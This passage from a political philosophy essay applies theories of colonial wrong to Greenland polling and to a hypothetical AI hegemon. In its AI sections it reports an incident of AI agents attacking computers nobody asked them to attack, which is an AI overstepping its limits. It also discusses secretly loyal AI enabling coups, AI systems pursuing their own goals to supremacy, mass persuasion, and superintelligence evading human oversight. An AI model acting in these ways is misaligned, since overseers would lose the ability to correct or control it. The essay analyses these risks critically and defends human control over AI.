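Respondents also had practical reasons for saying no. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, most worried that American models of health care, education and care for the elderly would replace the Danish ones. In the poll, 3 per cent viewed American welfare programmes favourably and 59 per cent unfavourably. An instrumentalist can therefore explain much of the opposition without supposing that Greenlanders value deciding for themselves. To test that explanation, a pollster would have to ask Greenlanders whether they would join the United States if it guaranteed them the same services and incomes. Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said there was no chance that the United States would pay for a Scandinavian welfare system in Greenland.

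The answers on independence suggest that Greenlanders care about both self-rule and living standards. Verian found that 56 per cent would vote for independence and 28 per cent against, but 45 per cent did not want it if it lowered their standard of living. TRT World's *Overwhelming majority of Greenlanders oppose becoming part of US* reports that 55 per cent would choose Danish citizenship over American, while 8 per cent would choose American. This preference does not show support for Danish rule, because the question offered only those two citizenships and most of the same people said they would vote for independence.

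Reyner reports that 54 per cent of respondents in the 2026 survey were worried that the United States might use military force to take control of the island. That makes the refusals more convincing, since people were saying no to a country they feared. If most had said yes, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because neither Ypi nor Stilz would count agreement given out of fear.

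Polls are weaker evidence of the powers that other countries hold over Greenland. Since 2009 Greenlanders have had a legal right to choose independence by referendum, but the Danish parliament must also consent to the terms. Political Wire's *Greenlanders Still Seek Independence After U.S. Deal* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report of October 2026 that a new security agreement has given the United States expanded military access to the island. According to the same report, a commission on the legal steps to independence will publish its findings early in 2027. If Greenlanders then vote to leave, they can end Denmark's legal authority, but American forces may well remain.

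## Which accounts would condemn rule by an AI hegemon

If American forces stayed in Greenland after Danish rule ended, the United States would have power over a country it did not govern. A large enough lead in artificial intelligence might give its holder that kind of power over most of the world. An AI hegemon is a state, a company or an AI system whose lead in advanced AI gives it decisive power over other peoples. None exists today, but several writers have warned about one since 2025, and some want the right country to become one first.

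### Three possible hegemons

Most of these writers picture the hegemon as a state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two advantages that a state might gain from superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would survive. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome their nuclear weapons too, leaving them at its mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain this position, and hope that the threat will deter states from trying.

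The comparison with the Aztecs omits Cortés's thousands of Tlaxcalan allies and the smallpox epidemic that helped him. Bauschard (2026) raises a similar doubt about AI in *The Race to What?*, asking which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances should matter so little. He may be right that no lead in AI will amount to hegemony, but we can still ask what would be wrong with that hegemony if one did.

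Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to lead in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if the United States and its democratic allies achieved predominance in powerful AI, they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of the technology. He most fears the Chinese Communist Party as a hegemon, but he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes slowing the improvement of AI models, and he thinks coordination could allow this without the United States losing its lead. He adds that society must have a say in how the technology is used, but giving American society a say would not give Kenyans one.

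Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world will have any say if the United States and China set the pace. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the American investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Andreessen objects to China dominating the world, whereas a republican philosopher objects to any country doing so.

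A company could also be a hegemon, as the East India Company was in Bengal. Today's AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, as Amodei points out, but some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that private firms already set rules about speech, visibility and access on a huge scale, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. It calls this "power without recognized authorship". In Stilz's terms, users of these systems are takers of the rules and not makers.

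The third possibility is that an AI system governs on its own account. Amodei cites an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a government that used them to gain supremacy might unintentionally hand it to them.

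Which kind of hegemon we are dealing with depends on who can change what the AI does. If a company's engineers can retrain it, the company rules through it, and if a government can give the engineers orders, the government does. An AI system is itself the hegemon only if nobody can correct it. Outsiders may not be able to tell who has this control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the leaders of an AI project could build systems, including military robots, that were secretly loyal to them. The report is about people seizing power in their own country, but whoever seized power in the leading AI state would also acquire its power over everyone else.

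### Power that nobody uses

A state that used AI to govern another people would be a colonial ruler with more capable tools, and each account would apply to it as to any other colonial ruler. People governed this way by a company would have much the same complaints, although they would not be ruled by another people, because a company's shareholders are not a people.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper says foreign governments may most fear "trampling", in which the United States would use this advantage to undermine their country's survival. It is harder to say what would be wrong with American hegemony if the United States had this advantage but left every other country alone.

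The table compares that case with one in which an AI system has replaced every government without asking, rules all peoples equally well, and cannot be voted out. The listed philosophers developed their accounts for colonies or states, so these verdicts are inferences from the conditions those accounts set.

| Account | Hegemon could coerce others but does not | AI system rules all peoples alike | Condition that matters most |
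|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's 2004 test | Not wrong | Depends | Whether the AI displaced legitimate states through a serious injustice |
| Weltman | Not wrong | Not wrong | Good effects |
| Democratic view | Not wrong | Wrong | Whether people have a vote |
| Valentini, equal status | Not wrong | Depends | Whether people need an equal say or only equal treatment |
| Valentini, disrespect | Not wrong | Wrong if the community was reasonably just | Whether the AI broke the community's accepted rules |
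| Ypi | Not wrong | Wrong | Whether somebody has imposed common rules |
| Stilz | Not wrong | Depends | Whether people freely affirm their institutions, and can withdraw their support |
| Altman and Wellman, Renzo | Not wrong | Wrong | Whether a people can still make its own decisions |
| Pettit | Wrong | Wrong | Whether people control the power over them |
| Agrawal and Buchanan's fundamental wrong | Depends | Depends | Whether the hegemon treats people as unfit to manage their own affairs |
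| Saeed | Not wrong | Wrong | Whether people's claim to decide on self-rule counts |
| Margalit and Raz | Depends | Depends | Whether cultures prosper and have others' respect |
| Ferguson and Veneziani | Not wrong | Wrong | Who makes the laws and controls the borders |
| Moore's second wrong, taking land | Not wrong | Not wrong | Nobody loses land in either case |

Only the republican account clearly condemns power that its holder never uses. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for applying republican liberty to AI, quotes Pettit's early description of domination as a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". A state with a strategic monopoly has that capacity even if its leaders are kind.

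Weaker countries would defer to a hegemon without waiting for a threat, which helps defend the republican account against the objection that it faults a hegemon that has done nothing. A trade minister who knew that the hegemon could shut down her country's power grid might drop a tariff before anybody mentioned the grid. Once the hegemon hints at what it could do, Ypi and Renzo can object too, since both think that threats can wrong a people.

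A hegemon that imposes a single rule on everyone falls between one that rules and one that merely could. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that a state could use its advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or military action, and so make its dominance permanent. Ypi's account would condemn such a ban even if it made the world safer, because one party would have made the rule for all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats countries unequally, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but other states signed it and can withdraw with three months' notice.

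The danger might still be serious enough to outweigh the wrong. A state that stopped another country from building an uncontrollable AI could be like a neighbour who breaks down a door to reach a screaming child. But if the state then made itself permanently supreme, it would be like the neighbour keeping the house, which the emergency would not excuse.

Amodei's proposal to contain autocracies raises a different problem for republicans. Pettit thinks only representative states have a claim against domination from outside, so on his view the Chinese government would have no such claim against a coalition of democracies. Gädeke's view is more plausible here. Amodei says the Chinese people have no voice in their government's actions, and if a foreign coalition gained decisive power over that government, the people would have no voice in the coalition's actions either.

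The mutual threat of sabotage would let some states check a would-be hegemon, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff between AI superpowers. Ghana could not credibly threaten an American data centre, so the standoff would protect Ghana only as long as the superpowers disagreed about how to treat it.

Companies can have unused power too. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His refusal was arguably only a failure to help. Cutting off a country whose hospitals, courts and army all ran on one company's AI would be interference, because the country would no longer have the staff to manage without it and would be worse off than if it had never used it. The country's government could regulate the company, but if the company could respond by leaving, it would still be acting largely with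 impunity.

The territorial accounts apply least to such cases. A hegemon might need land for data centres and mines, and it could commit Moore's second wrong by evicting people to get it, as Britain evicted the Chagos Islanders to make room for an American base. But it could probably buy the land instead. Ferguson and Veneziani can condemn more, because they count control over borders and resources as territorial rights. A company that decided what information could enter a country would be exercising one of these rights, even if it owned no land there.

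### Rule without local helpers

About a thousand British officials in the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people in 1900. They could do so only because Indians collected the taxes, kept the records and served in the police and army. In his non-cooperation campaign of 1920, Gandhi tried to exploit this dependence by persuading Indians to stop doing that work.

An AI hegemon might not need such help. Amodei writes that current autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people are sometimes unwilling to be inhumane. Forethought expects that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. If surveillance systems could find every organiser and drones could guard every building, the readiness to rebel that Pettit relies on would no longer be a check, even if elections continued.

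This also weakens Stilz's practical argument for affirmation. A hegemon that could easily prevent unrest would have less reason to care whether its subjects affirmed its rule, so her case would depend on the more controversial claim that affirmation is valuable in itself.

### Can an AI system be party to fair terms?

Ypi wants peoples to associate on equal and reciprocal terms. A state or a company can accept terms and then keep or break them, but it is less clear that an AI system can. Legislators could make an AI system a legal person, like a company, so that it could sign contracts and be sued. But *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) asks whether human law would remain sovereign if it faced entities that could plan and act far beyond human comprehension.

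Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is the most direct application of political philosophy to an AI governor. It draws on Jürgen Habermas's view that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost argues that a superintelligent governor takes no part in this kind of human communication, so its laws would come from outside the community. This seems too quick, because an AI system that answered objections and revised its proposals would be doing much of what we expect from a participant in a discussion.

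The greater obstacle is that nobody could force the system to keep an agreement. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, partly because of treaties the Cherokee had signed with the federal government. The Cherokee lost their land anyway. Both sides were human and understood what a treaty was, but one could ignore the treaties. If an AI system could do the same to all of us, the terms would be reciprocal only as long as it chose to observe them.

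Peoples could instead agree on terms and appoint an AI system to carry them out, as Genoa hired its podestà. Rost considers a similar arrangement, in which the system has authority only over a specified matter, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

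Even so, he finds structural failures on four of the six dimensions he examines, including accountability and non-domination. Legislators can oversee a central bank without understanding everything it does, because they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. If the governor's explanations are poor, they can still use their power of appointment. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together if applied to a superintelligent system, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. He adds that several AI systems checking one another might do better.

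Rost may overstate how much people need to understand to keep control. A patient can dismiss her surgeon without knowing any anatomy. If the AI's authority lapsed every five years unless each people voted to renew it, nobody would have to prove that it had abused its power. This would work only if the AI could not stay on after losing a vote and could not win every vote by manipulating voters.

### Knowing what people want

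An AI system might learn people's wishes so well that it never did anything they would have rejected. If colonial rule was wrong because rulers ignored what their subjects wanted, such a system would seem to do nothing wrong.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) offers some support for this. It defines domination as shaping another's conduct to serve one's own goals, and contrasts it with assistance, which means supporting another's choices because they matter to that person's idea of a good life. A system that always assisted people would not dominate them on this definition, but on Pettit's it would, like Valentini's benevolent master, if it could stop assisting them whenever it liked.

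People are in control if the system follows their wishes because they can command it, as the man with the alcohol cabinet instructs his friend, but not if it follows them out of goodwill, even if it behaves identically however long it rules.

A people often has no settled wish until its members have argued about the question. In Tokelau, support for self-government rose between the first vote and the second. An AI system could perhaps have predicted both results, but if it had acted on a prediction, Tokelauans would have missed the debate that produced the result. Renzo and Stilz both value deciding together, so on their accounts, acting on even a perfect prediction would leave out something valuable. A people could still use predictions to inform its debates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends treating AI summaries of public opinion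 as aids to self-discovery, and warns that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

### If the AI really does govern better

Colonial officials were usually wrong when they claimed to govern better than their subjects could, but a superintelligent system might be right to claim this. If so, would it still be repeating the assumption that Agrawal and Buchanan condemn, that people cannot manage their own affairs?

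An AI hegemon could claim superior skill without implying that the people it rules are incompetent. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, and nobody concludes that grandmasters are incompetent adults who should let a program choose their moves. The claim is also less insulting than Mill's defense of colonial rule, because it does not rank one people below another.

Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is entitled to give orders. We let adults make poor decisions about their own lives, and overrule people for their own good mainly when they are children or seriously incapacitated. A system that overruled competent adults because it knew better would therefore give them the status of children, even if it had no false beliefs about their abilities. Agrawal and Buchanan could object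 to this as they could to the respectful governor.

The AI's subjects would be worse off in one respect than the peoples Mill and the League of Nations treated as wards, whose rulers at least described their tutelage as temporary. No human population is likely to catch up with a superintelligent system, so if superior skill were enough to justify ruling, the AI's subjects could never expect to be free.

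A defender of AI rule could answer that human self-government may become inadequate, not just worse than AI rule. If almost anybody could make a lethal virus, governments that coped well enough in 1990 might no longer be able to protect anyone's life. This is a serious argument, because Altman and Wellman's account protects only peoples that can govern themselves adequately. But the League's Covenant made a similar argument when it justified its mandates partly by "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". If the argument is sound this time, it justifies giving an AI authority over viruses, much like the limited mandate in Rost's proposal, but not over which languages schools teach.

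An AI that only advises might gradually come to rule. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but not to let its score determine the sentence. Rost thinks this distinction works as long as judges can form their own opinions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent, and warns that citizens who never felt qualified to could lose self-respect. Still, people can stop following even good advice, but they might not be able to stop obeying an AI hegemon.

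### When the ruler can change people's minds

Stilz holds that foreign rule can become legitimate if people freely affirm it. AI may make affirmation easier to produce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions "super-persuasion" as a way of gaining decisive power without violence. Amodei thinks future AI companions that had known people for years could essentially brainwash many or most of them, and that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment of attack.

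The best evidence on how persuasive current systems are is much more modest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

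The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than members of the public and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The debaters matched the AI systems only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

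In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They no longer detected any effect on donations.

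These results do not show that AI can make people loyal to a foreign ruler. A person can change her mind about a policy without changing her mind about who should govern her. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and had no reason to think their partner wanted power over them. A Kanak voter would presumably be more suspicious of a chatbot from the French government. But the experiments did not test what happens when people talk to the same system every day for years, or when nobody is allowed to argue back. A small lasting effect could also matter in a vote as close as Tokelau's second referendum, though a two-point shift on an opinion scale need not mean two more votes in every hundred.

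For affirmation, the way the AI persuaded people may matter more than the size of the effect. It seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. That is closer to debate than to Renzo's hypnosis. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing the inaccuracies. People who affirm a government because of false statements they could not check have not endorsed the government they actually live under.

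We cannot discount all affirmation that follows persuasion, since politicians and newspapers persuade people too. Stilz requires freedom of speech and association, which would rule out a hegemon that silenced its critics, but not clearly one that let them speak and out-argued them a million times a day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying AI could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Stilz's account would be stronger if it also required that the opposition have access to comparable systems that the ruler does not control. Together with her later condition that people must be able to withdraw a government's authority, this requirement would bring her account close to Pettit's.

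### One ruler for everyone

If an AI system ruled all peoples equally, no people would rule another, so by definition this would not be colonial rule. Several complaints about colonial rule would not apply, including those about racial contempt and wealth flowing to the ruling country. Kolodny's complaint might not apply either, because he thinks we object to ranking below other people, and it is not obvious that an AI system is somebody one can rank below.

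Under the AI, everyone would be equally unable to change the laws, like the subjects of Valentini's totalitarian state. This equality among the ruled would not be enough for Ypi, because somebody else would still have made the association and its rules. Renzo can say that every community would have lost its power to decide, and to a republican it makes no difference how many other people are in the same position.

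Equal treatment might also favour some peoples over others. Suppose the system applied one land law worldwide that let owners sell any field to anybody. The law would change little for farmers in Iowa. But the constitution of the Pacific country of Vanuatu reserves land for its customary owners and their descendants, so the law would overturn village life there. If the system had learned from American texts or engineers to treat land as something to sell, islanders could reasonably complain that they were being ruled according to another people's way of life, even though no American was giving orders.

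The colonial objection would apply more directly if most peoples had chosen the AI and one had refused. If every country except Vanuatu voted to let the system govern the world and then made Vanuatu accept it, the islanders would live under the same laws as everyone else, but the other countries would have chosen those laws for themselves and imposed them on Vanuatu.
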